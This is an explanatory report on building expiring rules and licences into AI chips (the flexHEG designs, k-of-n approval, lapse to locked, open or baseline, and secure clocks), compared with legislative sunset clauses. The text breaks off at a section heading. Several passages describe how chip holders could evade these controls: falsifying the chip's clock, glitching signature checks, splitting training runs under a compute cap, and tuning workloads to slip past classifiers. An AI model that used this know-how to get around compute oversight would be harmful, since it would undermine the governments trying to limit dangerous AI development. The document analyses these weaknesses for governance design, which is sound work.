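# Expiry dates and trustworthy clocks for rules enforced by AI chips

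## How rules on an AI chip can be made to expire

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic behind modern AI models; Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Developers of the most capable models need very large numbers of them, and only a few firms can make them. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed building rules on AI into the hardware. For instance, a chip might block any training run above a certain size, or work only in the country its maker sold it to. Under some of these proposals, the rule, or the permission to use the chip, lapses after a fixed period unless several governments jointly renew it.

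The most detailed designs are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the general idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. They start from the problem that governments that distrust each other may be unwilling to limit their own AI developers unless they can see that rivals are doing the same. It is hard to find an inspector whom all of them would allow inside their data centres, but a device whose design every side can audit might do the checking instead.

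### The parts of the design

Each accelerator sits in a sealed case with a much smaller guarantee processor, which checks and enforces the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour placing this processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, where it can read and stop the traffic. For existing machines, they suggest modifying or replacing the network card that links accelerators across a data centre. The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock and enough computing power to recheck samples of the accelerator's work. They put the useful level of computing power at about 1/192 of that of one Nvidia Blackwell chip.

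The case protects the guarantee processor from the chip's holder, who has physical access to the device and can take as long as needed to attack it. A tamper-evident case only shows an inspector afterwards that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive case has sensors in its walls, such as a fine conducting mesh whose electrical resistance changes when somebody drills through it. If the sensors detect a break, the device erases its secret keys or destroys the accelerator with a surge of voltage. A battery keeps the sensors working when somebody cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne argue that rules about future use need the responsive kind, since a holder who doesn't mind getting caught could break open a tamper-evident case and keep using the chip. They concede that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

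The rules in force at any moment form the ruleset, which reaches the chip as data or as firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Rulesets have to change, and the guarantee processor uses digital signatures to accept changes only from authorized people. A signer keeps a private key, a secret number, and gives out a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but can't use that key to produce a signature. If even one character of the file is altered, the check fails.

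Several parties can share this power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, calls the signers "approvers". They would probably be major states or groups of states, and the guarantee processor receives their public keys during assembly. The approvers whose signatures can extend a ruleset or licence make up the renewal authority. Under k-of-n approval, an update takes effect once any k of the n approvers have signed it. If k is three and there are five approvers, any three can approve an update. Petrie and Aarne present the check as a short program that computes a fingerprint of the update and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips signatures from unlisted keys and repeat signatures from the same approver, tests the rest against the stored public keys, and accepts the update as soon as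 it has counted k valid signatures. The choice of k determines which states can force or block a change.

### What can carry an end date

In the simplest case, the rules themselves expire. In the flexHEG scheme, each signed ruleset includes its own lifetime, for example three months, after which the holder has to install a newer ruleset or obtain an extension.

A chip's permission to run can also expire while its rules stay the same. This permission comes as a licence, a signed message that lets the chip run for a stated time or amount of use. The guarantee processor tracks how long the chip has operated since the last licence arrived and blocks it once that period is too long. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each licence name the oldest version of the ruleset it will work with, so that a holder who wants the next licence must first install the current rules. Licences can be delivered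 by any route, including a memory stick carried into the building, so the chip needs no internet connection. An authority can also withhold a licence from one company or country, whereas a ruleset normally applies to every chip. Petrie and colleagues describe expiry as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because a holder can block an incoming command to stop.

The authority's own power to sign could also expire. Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change which parties may approve later updates, and how many of them must agree. Adding an end date to the approvers' keys would be a small further step, but the consequences depend heavily on what else expires. If the keys expire and the ruleset has no end date, nobody can loosen the rules, tighten them or repair a fault. If the chips also need licences, each chip stops when its last licence runs out, and nobody can restart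 it. Anyone who wants the authority to be temporary first has to decide what the chips should do after it ends.

A licence's lifetime also needs a starting point. If it runs from the date of issue, the guarantee processor must have the correct calendar date. If it runs from installation, the processor only needs to measure elapsed time, but a holder might collect several 90-day licences and load them one after another, unless something else in the licence prevents this.

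### One chip on its last day

Suppose a chip's holder installs a ruleset with a 90-day lifetime on 1 January 2027. The ruleset blocks any training run that uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of such runs. If a valid renewal arrives in March, the end date moves back and the holder notices nothing. Without a renewal, the ruleset expires on 1 April, and what happens next depends on a choice the designers made before the chip left the factory.

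When rules lapse to locked, the guarantee processor stops passing data to the accelerator. Everything running on the chip halts, including work that no rule forbade. The holder can't use the chip again until enough approvers sign a renewal and someone loads it.

Under lapse to open, by contrast, the limit of 10^26 operations disappears on 1 April and the holder may start a run of any size. The nearest published idea is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. An owner voluntarily places chips under a ruleset for a fixed time, cannot remove it early, and can prove to others that it is in place. When the time is up, the owner is free again. To avoid a gap, they suggest that each party promise to renew some time before the old commitment ends, which would warn the others if a party meant to back out. Unlike a restriction that governments renew jointly, a binding commitment lets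 the owner decide whether to continue.

Under lapse to baseline, the chip falls back to a fixed, limited set of uses that no authority can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permitted use. The chip could run any computation if the chip belongs to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, or it could run specific workloads that authorities have already signed as safe, such as answering users' requests with a named model and its safeguards. On 1 April, the holder in the example could keep serving customers with an approved model but could not continue a large training run. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it limits what an authority can do to owners by refusing to renew.

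Nobody can reliably force holders to update a baseline, so a loophole in it may stay open for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is hard to set, because a generous baseline leaves the rules little to govern, while a very small one is hardly better for the holder than a locked chip.

### Which clock error helps whom

In all of these designs, the guarantee processor compares a clock reading with an end date. The holder physically possesses the clock and may try to make it wrong, so the designers want a secure clock, one whose reading the holder cannot change without being detected. Whether a holder would want the clock to run ahead or behind depends on what happens at expiry.

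| Outcome at expiry | Slow, frozen or reset clock | Fast clock |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse to locked | Holder gains: the chip runs past its end date | Holder loses: the chip stops early |
| Lapse to open | Holder loses: the restriction outlasts its end date | Holder gains: the restriction ends early |
| Lapse to baseline | Holder usually gains: the wider permissions last longer | Holder usually loses: the chip drops to limited uses early |

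The gains also differ in size. If the clock runs at s times its true speed, a 90-day ruleset lasts 90/s days. At half speed it lasts 180 days, and with a frozen clock it never expires. Setting the clock back to 1 January every March has the same effect as freezing it. So the holder of a locking chip who defeats the clock once may never need another renewal. A fast clock brings the end date forward by at most 90 days, but the holder of a chip that has lapsed to open has no reason to install another ruleset, so the chip may stay unrestricted permanently.

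The table has "usually" in the entry for baseline chips because of the loopholes. A baseline is meant to be stricter than the full ruleset, and if it is, the holder wants to delay the switch to it. But a holder who has found an unpatched flaw in the baseline would speed up the clock to make the switch happen sooner.

A monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up, can expose a clock that somebody has set back, but it doesn't protect against a clock that jumps forward. This matters little to the authority behind a chip that locks when its rule expires, because a holder who set the clock forward would only shut down his own machine. It matters a great deal when expiry lifts the restriction, because the holder could set the clock forward to escape it early.

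People other than the holder might also interfere with a chip's clock. A saboteur who could set the clocks forward on a rival's chips would shut down the rival's data centre if those chips lock at expiry. Where restrictions instead lift at expiry, a government or manufacturer that wanted them to last would gain from slowing the clocks, so the holder also has reason to want a trustworthy clock.

The outcome at expiry also affects whether the holder will install the renewal message. If the chip locks, the holder wants the renewal and will fetch it. If the chip lapses to open, the holder does best by never loading the renewal. Even with a perfectly accurate clock, the approvers could sign a renewal in March and the limit would still disappear on 1 April because the holder never loaded the message. Petrie and colleagues raise the same difficulty about stop commands, which fail because the owner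 controls what information reaches the device. A restriction that lapses to open therefore needs something besides a secure clock, such as proof to the other parties that each chip has installed the renewal.

### What exists so far

Some of the components are already in commercial use. Many devices check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware when they start up, and some refuse versions older than a stored number. IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic processors in cases that hold the highest rating for physical protection under the American FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update from the manufacturer might make existing accelerators depend on periodic authorisation. This would be the quickest route to expiring licences, but a weaker one, because an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check can sometimes get false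 firmware accepted.

The complete system does not exist. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use from outside but does not enforce rules on the chip. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. It placed on-chip metering of computation, which includes the flexHEG design, in the class "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to carry it. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into new accelerators, counted from when a manufacturer starts work. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely given Ansari's ratings,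 except perhaps for partial versions that rely on firmware or parts added to existing machines.

The political side is less developed. No multilateral scheme of this kind is operating, and no group of states has set up a renewal authority. The closest recent development is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, the White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, alongside a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. A renewal authority would require much more of both governments, which would have to hold keys to the same chips and agree by a fixed date whether to use them.

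The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not bring that closer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that Washington would go on restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which two Chinese ministries opposed. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from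 US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

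## The case for chips that lock unless renewed

Supporters of locking chips often point to smuggling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators in about seven months, using false shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. Once such chips arrive, neither the seller nor the government can control them. Because a smuggler can block any command to stop, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip when an expected signal fails to arrive, so blocking every message would also stop the chip.

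### Licences for chips that nobody can reach

Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a lock of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They would put a hardened security module, much like the later guarantee processor, on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the authorities require one, a current licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Either could refuse to renew it for an owner who bought the chip in breach of an export agreement, or who won't take part in a legally required check on how it is used. They hope that control over individual buyers would reduce the need for broad export bans, which cost American firms sales. They also want to use the lock to make owners install fixes for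 security flaws.

Kulp and co-authors at RAND, another American research institute, published a similar proposal in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises its three components: a licence that sets how much the chip may do, a meter on the chip that tracks how much it has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could record elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations, clock cycles or data moved to memory. The throttling could be partial, for example by slowing only memory transfers.

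The licence needs protection against forgery, reuse and copying. The provider's signature stops holders from writing their own licences. A serial number that rises with each new licence lets the chip reject one it has already used, and a device number stops the holder from using the same licence on other chips. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

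Licensing each chip individually only helps against smuggling if the authority knows which chips to refuse. A front company could buy accelerators legally, ship them abroad, and keep requesting licences in its own name. It could then forward the licences to wherever the chips had gone. CNAS therefore wants a way to track who owns each chip, along with some inspections. O'Gara and colleagues discuss timing how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places, which limits how far away it can be. Theft from a warehouse is easier to deal with, because the victim will probably report it and the authority can then refuse to renew the stolen chips' licences.

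Refusing to renew anyone's licence requires no such knowledge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for halting very large training runs. In normal times, a national regulator or treaty body could renew licences automatically. If it decided that training had become too dangerous, it would stop renewing them, and each chip would lock when its last licence expired, including licensed chips that the authority had lost track of.

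A licensing scheme would also include air-gapped chips, which aren't connected to outside networks. Military sites and security-conscious AI developers use air gaps to stop secrets from leaking. A scheme that needed a live connection would have to exempt these chips, but licences can be carried in by hand. Without licences, an agreement might need inspectors on site much more often. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes inspectors who at first have continuing physical access to chips, and lists offline licensing in firmware as a way to reduce their involvement. It also finds that as an agreement extends to smaller facilities, keeping known chips within it stays manageable, but finding hidden ones becomes intractable. Licensing doesn't help with hidden chips that were built without a lock.

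Several people worked on more than one of these proposals. Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG study. Petrie co-wrote the flexHEG study and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, and also published two licensing designs of his own. Kulp worked on both the RAND proposal and its restatement. Agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

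### How hard the lock is to break

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes the quickest version, a firmware update for existing chips. He thought chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. CNAS suggests starting with it anyway, on chips exported to places where diversion is likely, and then adding tamper-evident and finally tamper-proof hardware in later generations.

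Ansari notes that putting all enforcement in a single guarantee processor in a sealed case makes it easier to harden physically, but also creates a single point of failure. Petrie would instead scatter thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block checks for a current licence and does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. If a block finds no licence, it stops doing that job, and the chip's results come out wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

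This arrangement should help most against physical attacks, which an attacker has to repeat for each block. It helps less against a design mistake, because identical blocks share it, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. It doesn't help if somebody steals the key that signs the licences. To guard against that, he suggests splitting the signing power among several parties, as k-of-n approval does for rulesets.

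### The flexHEG scheme from signature to lock

An off-switch can work with rules that never change, but flexHEG is also meant to let governments revise the rules on chips already sold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes rulesets with limited lifetimes. Petrie and Aarne add licences that enforce a minimum version.

Suppose there are three approvers: two major states and a bloc of smaller ones. A holder installs version 4 of the ruleset on 1 January 2027. It lasts 90 days, so it expires on 1 April by the onboard clock. The holder also loads a 30-day licence on 10 January, which is valid until 9 February.

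On 15 January, engineers discover that version 4 undercounts the size of certain training runs. The three approvers draft and sign a correction, version 5. In the basic scheme, any one of them could block it by refusing to sign. This rule is meant to prevent any government or small group from using the chips for its own political ends, but it also means that the rules can be only as strict as the approver least worried about risk will accept. If the three can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of signatures can extend the old one.

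The holder downloads version 5 or has someone carry it in. The guarantee processor checks the three signatures and installs the file, after which it will not go back to version 4. Version 5 contains its own lifetime, so the countdown starts again.

A holder who benefits from the undercounting may prefer not to install version 5, and the chip will keep running for a few weeks because the January licence is still valid. But every licence issued after the correction requires version 5 or later. When the old licence ends on 9 February, the guarantee processor won't accept a new one until the holder has updated, and if the holder loads nothing, the chip locks that day. Without the licence, version 4 would have lasted until 1 April, so the minimum version lets the authority retire a faulty ruleset before it expires.

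The approvers can choose a different lifetime for each new ruleset. *International Security Applications* suggests about one month for the earliest versions, which are most likely to have serious bugs, and longer periods, such as three months, once the firmware is stable. The approvers could shorten lifetimes again if AI began to change so quickly that the rules needed frequent revision.

### Why asking holders to update fails

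Forced updates are intrusive, and Petrie and Aarne think voluntary ones are enough if the aim is only to show other parties what a chip has been doing. Through remote attestation, a guarantee processor can sign a statement about which ruleset it is running, using a key that the holder can't extract. Other parties can then see which rules applied and disregard evidence produced under old ones. But voluntary updates can't make everybody follow new rules, because a holder can choose not to install them.

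Governments might try to fix this by demanding attestation and threatening to retaliate against anyone whose ruleset was out of date. But if two states agree to lower the limit on training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the first could install the new ruleset on Monday and send the other a signed statement to prove it, then restore the old ruleset on Tuesday and start a run that only the old limit allows. The statement was true when the processor signed it, so checking it would not reveal the change.

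Designers can prevent this by making the guarantee processor refuse older versions, as flexHEG generally assumes. But then nobody who has installed the stricter ruleset can go back, so whoever updates last has an advantage. The first state can wait until its rival has updated, then invent a technical delay and keep the old limit on its own machines. Until it updates, only it can still carry out the larger runs. It can also claim that some of its chips went missing in transit and so can't attest to anything. Expiry deals with both tricks, because the old ruleset stops working whatever the holder claims.

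Voluntary updating also means that rules can only be loosened, because holders will install a ruleset that permits more and ignore one that permits less. *International Security Applications* describes one situation in which governments might want this, where a major accident leads them to ban almost all large workloads and they then add exceptions as they learn which ones are safe. Even then, they couldn't force anybody to repair a flaw in the original firmware. In most other situations, they would need to tighten the rules at some point. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better training methods to make any fixed limit on computation out of date, because developers will need less computation to get the same capabilities.

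The flexHEG authors do accept that retaliation might be enough in some cases. They give a simple model of two rival powers in which keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each. Let W be the value of winning an AI race outright, d the probability that such a race ends in disaster for both, and p the probability that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Defeat and disaster both count as 0. Cheating first is then worth W(1 − d)p on average, and neither side gains from it as long as

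W(1 − d)p < 1.

With the paper's example values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds while p is below 0.74. Raising W, the value of winning, to 2 lowers that limit to about 0.56. The inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them.

A state that stalls on an update is trying to raise p, and a working lock prevents this. The lock also makes the collapse of an agreement less dangerous. If an agreement based only on attestation collapses, both sides still own large numbers of unrestricted chips and can put them to forbidden uses the same day. But the lock increases the reward for secretly breaking it, since the rival's chips remain restricted. The authors think this could make agreements based on enforced rulesets less stable than those based on attestation. They are less worried if breaking the lock requires slow physical work on each chip. But they can't rule out a firmware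 flaw that would unlock large numbers of devices at once, and they think this possibility might deter some states from signing.

### Choosing the lifetime

An authority that can force updates still has to wait for existing licences to run out. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a three-month licence, which lets the holder ignore a new rule for up to three months. If a licence lasts L days, the longest possible delay is L days and each chip needs about 365/L licences a year. Halving the licence length therefore halves the longest delay but doubles the number of licences needed. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the calendar, the average delay is L/2 days.

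| Licence lifetime | Longest delay before a new rule applies | Average delay | Licences per chip per year | Licences per year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | about 4 | about 400,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | about 12 | about 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | about 52 | about 5.2 million |
| 1 day | 1 day | half a day | 365 | 36.5 million |

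How much a delay matters depends on what the holder can do before the licence expires. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, a cluster of 100,000 chips completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If the approvers ban runs of that size just after the holder has loaded a 90-day licence, the holder still has time for three of them. With a fresh 7-day licence, the chips would lock about a quarter of the way through the first. A cluster of a million chips would finish a run in about three days, before even a fresh 7-day licence expired. On these figures, 90 days is much too long for stopping a dangerous run at short notice, though it might be acceptable for routine corrections.

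The burden of short licences is harder to estimate. One file can contain the licences for an entire building, so a courier with a memory stick would deliver five million licences a year in 52 trips. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips and how much use each licence should allow. More deliveries also mean more chances of an accidental lockout. Petrie wants licences to last for days so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a backup. The shortest sensible lifetime is therefore probably the time it takes to repair the delivery route, plus some margin.

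Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes to make frequent renewal easier at isolated sites. A data diode is a link that can physically carry information in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An air-gapped data centre could receive new licences through it every day without a site visit, and no secrets could leave by the same link.

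This wouldn't be enough for Petrie's own later design. Each of his security blocks generates a nonce and accepts only a licence made for that nonce, so the chip has to send out its nonces before it can receive a usable licence. With 1,000 blocks and a 128-bit nonce for each, that comes to only 16 kilobytes per chip. But nonces are random numbers, which look the same as encrypted data to an outside observer. The security officer at a military site would have to let out a file without being able to tell whether it contained nonces or stolen secrets. A site that allows only one-way links would need licences that the chip can check without a fresh nonce, using serial numbers and a trustworthy clock instead.

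Work from 2026 mostly refines how offline renewal would operate. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model for governing AI agents, separates licensing from enforcement. People decide online, at fairly long intervals, whether to sign a new licence with a budget and an expiry date. The chip measures its own use continuously and offline, and stops when the budget is used up or the licence expires. The hardware also has a fixed maximum that no licence can raise, which would limit the damage from an authority that grants too much or a stolen signing key. The chip can only enforce the last decision it received, so the licence's lifetime still determines how soon a new decision takes effect.

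Gomes would penalise late renewals less severely. Hardware would report on its compliance at regular intervals, using a connection when one is available, and a missed report would restrict what the chip can do without immediately shutting it down. Short intervals are easier to accept if a delayed courier means that a data centre loses some capacity rather than its whole service. But this leniency would also weaken a pause, since a holder who had stopped cooperating would keep the remaining capacity.

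### Whether the chip can check the rules

A small processor can easily check a signature and an end date. Working out whether a training run obeys the ruleset is much harder, and Petrie and Aarne have doubts about every method they consider.

The least demanding method is to classify a workload from patterns in power use, memory use and traffic between chips. It will sometimes flag innocent work, and the developer may then have to choose between revealing trade secrets and losing the use of the chips. It will also miss some banned work. A holder who doesn't mind getting caught can keep adjusting a banned workload until the classifier lets it through. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but rival states are unlikely to accept secret software inside their own data centres. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could review the records for disguised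 workloads, and that better models could later recheck old records.

Petrie and Aarne have more hope for a detailed log of every operation, which the guarantee processor would test by redoing a random sample. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do before it runs. Logging operations as they happen avoids this problem but produces a lot of data. Each accelerator would generate an estimated 10 kilobytes per second, so a cluster of 100,000 would generate a gigabyte per second. That is too much for each guarantee processor to keep a full copy, so the processors would have to divide up the analysis. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the logging system would take about 24 person-years of work, plus another four for basic checks and ten or more for harder ones, such as recognising reinforcement learning. They say it needs significant research before anybody can deploy it.

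A developer can get around even a simple cap on operations by stopping a run just below 10^26 operations, exporting the half-trained model, and bringing it back as though it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would make outside data wait three months unless an auditor vouched for it. They estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would then take at least 30 months. Honest developers would also have to wait three months or get an auditor's approval whenever they brought in new training data.

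These doubts strengthen the argument for forced updates in one respect, because early rulesets will contain mistakes that need correcting. They also suggest a simpler use of the lock. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which auditors examine evidence of how the chips have been used, and the authority issues the next licence only if the auditors are satisfied. The chip then doesn't have to analyse the workload. It only needs to verify a licence and detect when it has expired. But the audits may take skilled engineers a long time, and with a 7-day licence they would have to finish each one within a week.

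## The case for restrictions that end unless renewed

If a chip locks at expiry, its holder needs fresh signatures to keep using it, but if the restriction lifts at expiry, the governments that want the restriction need the signatures. Suppose five approvers control a rule against training runs above 10^26 operations, and any four of them can change the ruleset. If the rule has no end date, lifting it takes four signatures, so two approvers who want to keep it can do so for as long as the chips last. If the rule ends every 90 days unless four approvers renew it, two who object can end it by not signing.

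Expiry also limits the damage if the authority stops working. If the approvers quarrel, lose their keys or stop meeting, the restrictions on every chip end within 90 days. Under a design that locks chips without renewal, every chip would stop working, and a permanent rule would stay in force with nobody able to correct it. Expiry protects chip owners from a faction that seizes three of the five keys, because renewal takes four. A faction with four could renew the rule indefinitely.

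### The reasoning behind sunset clauses

Legislators have long used the same device in sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* traces the idea to Thomas Jefferson, who held that every law naturally expires after 19 years, then roughly the length of a generation. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired in March 1801 at the end of John Adams's presidency, so its opponents didn't have to pass a repeal.

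In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if legislators do nothing. The difference matters because blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. Elbridge Gerry used this argument in the first US Congress, during a debate on an import tax. He said that if the law had no end date, the president or a single house could prevent its repeal.

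Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit that the US Constitution places on army funding. He argued that legislators would have to vote on the army in public at least once every two years, and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn voters. He thought a harmful policy would be harder to sustain if a series of coalitions had to support it than if only one did. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A legislature might well repeal an obviously harmful permanent law, and it might examine a temporary one less carefully because it is temporary.

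Gersen's own case for temporary laws is strongest for newly recognised risks. Lawmakers know little at first, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned. Fear after a vivid event may also fade before the renewal date. Companies that know more than lawmakers have a reason to be honest, since they will face them again. AI developers probably know more than governments about what a training run of a given size can produce, and a developer who misled the approvers in January would have to deal with them again in March. Gersen compares temporary laws with venture capital, where investors pay in stages and can abandon a project between stages.

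A limit on training runs fits this description well, because the approvers would have to choose a number with little evidence about where the danger begins. But Gersen also says that if the first decision was right, a renewal vote mostly adds work and gives opponents another chance to defeat the rule. A mistaken lapse could do much more harm with chips than in ordinary lawmaking. A legislature can pass an expired law again the next month, but once a rule has expired and left a chip unrestricted, the chip's holder has no reason to reinstall it.

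End dates are also useful when power is transferred. Kouroutakis (2020) argues in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* that an end date prompts a full evaluation of how the new holder has used the power, which reduces the risk of abuse. States that let a joint body restrict their chips would be transferring power in this way, and some might agree only if the transfer ended unless renewed.

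### Whether renewal becomes a formality

Critics of sunset clauses mostly complain that laws containing them don't end. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) describes how the British House of Commons voted without debate in October 2016 to continue the Home Secretary's power to impose restrictions on suspected terrorists. Kouroutakis and Ranchordas, in *Snoozing Democracy*, find that emergency measures with end dates often outlast the emergency. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, follows a large American subsidy that began as a local response to a temporary problem and grew until it was very hard to repeal. Kysar (2011) doubts that end dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

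End dates may even help bad laws pass. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that legislators who worry that a law is excessive make it easier to enact by insisting on a sunset clause, which then fails to correct the excess. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, report a similar complaint, that the clause is the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through parliament. A government could likewise accept an intrusive chip design because it expected the restrictions to be brief, then find them renewed every quarter for a decade.

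But renewal isn't always automatic. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* defends the end date on Section 702, a US surveillance power, because it forces a public debate that the executive has to join. In Gersen's examples, Congress extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on employers, but let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse. *Approach with Caution* argues that end dates need an effective review process to work as a safeguard. A chip could check that four approvers had signed a renewal, but not whether any of them had reviewed the evidence.

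These cases are an imperfect guide to a renewal authority because most involve a single government that wanted to keep a power over other people. The authority's approvers would be rival states whose own chips were restricted, and two of the five could end the restriction by doing nothing. Routine renewal therefore seems less likely than in a national parliament, though the record of international bodies is better evidence.

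Another weakness, Gersen notes, is that people may put off the costly changes a temporary rule requires if they expect it to end. A developer who expected the limit on training runs to expire on 1 April could spend February and March buying chips and preparing a larger run.

### The nearest chip proposals

None of the CNAS, RAND or flexHEG chip designs lets an outside authority impose a restriction that ends unless renewed. Without a renewal, the chips stop, slow down or fall back to a baseline.

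Binding commitments do leave chips unrestricted when they end, but they are voluntary. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rivals who each fear committing first could take turns placing a small part of their chips under the commitment, so that neither risks everything at once. Rivals could also renew this way, recommitting a few chips at a time before the old term ends. If one side stopped, the other would have recommitted only slightly more of its chips.

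### Why a blocked renewal looks like no renewal

The holder of a chip that lapses to open can escape a renewal by never loading it. For example, if a ruleset ends on 1 April, four approvers might sign a renewal in March, but the holder could keep the file out of the building. The chip would then receive the same inputs as if nobody had signed anything, a clock reading of 1 April and no message, so it has to do the same thing in both cases.

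Designers could make the chip stay restricted in both cases, but then the restriction would continue without renewal, so the end date would have no effect. A stronger enclosure around the chip doesn't help, because the chip would still lack information about whether people elsewhere signed a file.

To distinguish the two cases, the chip needs a message that exists only when nobody has renewed. The simplest is a signed release, in which four of the five approvers state that they issued no renewal for the period starting on 1 April. The holder would willingly deliver it because it lifts the restriction. But two approvers could then keep every chip restricted by refusing to sign the release, even though a renewal needs four signatures. Two approvers have the same power under a permanent rule, which also takes four signatures to end.

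A better version asks each approver separately for a signed refusal to renew. If two of the five have refused, at most three can have signed a renewal, one fewer than it needs. In general, when a renewal takes k of n signatures, n − k + 1 refusals prove that it failed. Four approvers would then have to stay silent to keep the chips restricted, and four could have renewed the rule anyway.

The remaining flaw is that the refusal scheme doesn't count approvers who do nothing as refusing. Suppose three of the five approvers sign the renewal, one refuses and one has lost its key. The renewal has failed, so a true lapse to open would free the chips, but under the refusal scheme they stay restricted because the holder needs two refusals and has only one. If the authority collapsed completely, it would sign no refusals and its last ruleset would remain in force indefinitely, although this is one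 of the situations in which lapse to open should help most.

The scheme also assumes that no approver signs both a renewal and a refusal. A state might sign the renewal to restrict its rivals and secretly sign a refusal for use in its own data centres. *International Security Applications* describes a related trick, in which an approver agrees to a stricter ruleset and then secretly extends the old one for itself. Chips running on the extension cannot detect that the newer ruleset exists. The suggested remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a dedicated guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and reject conflicting requests. The details would need further research.

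Petrie and Aarne explain that a signature proves an approver signed an update, but proving that an approver didn't sign one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A state that had kept a spare copy of the key could still use it to sign.

### Moving the proof to a public log

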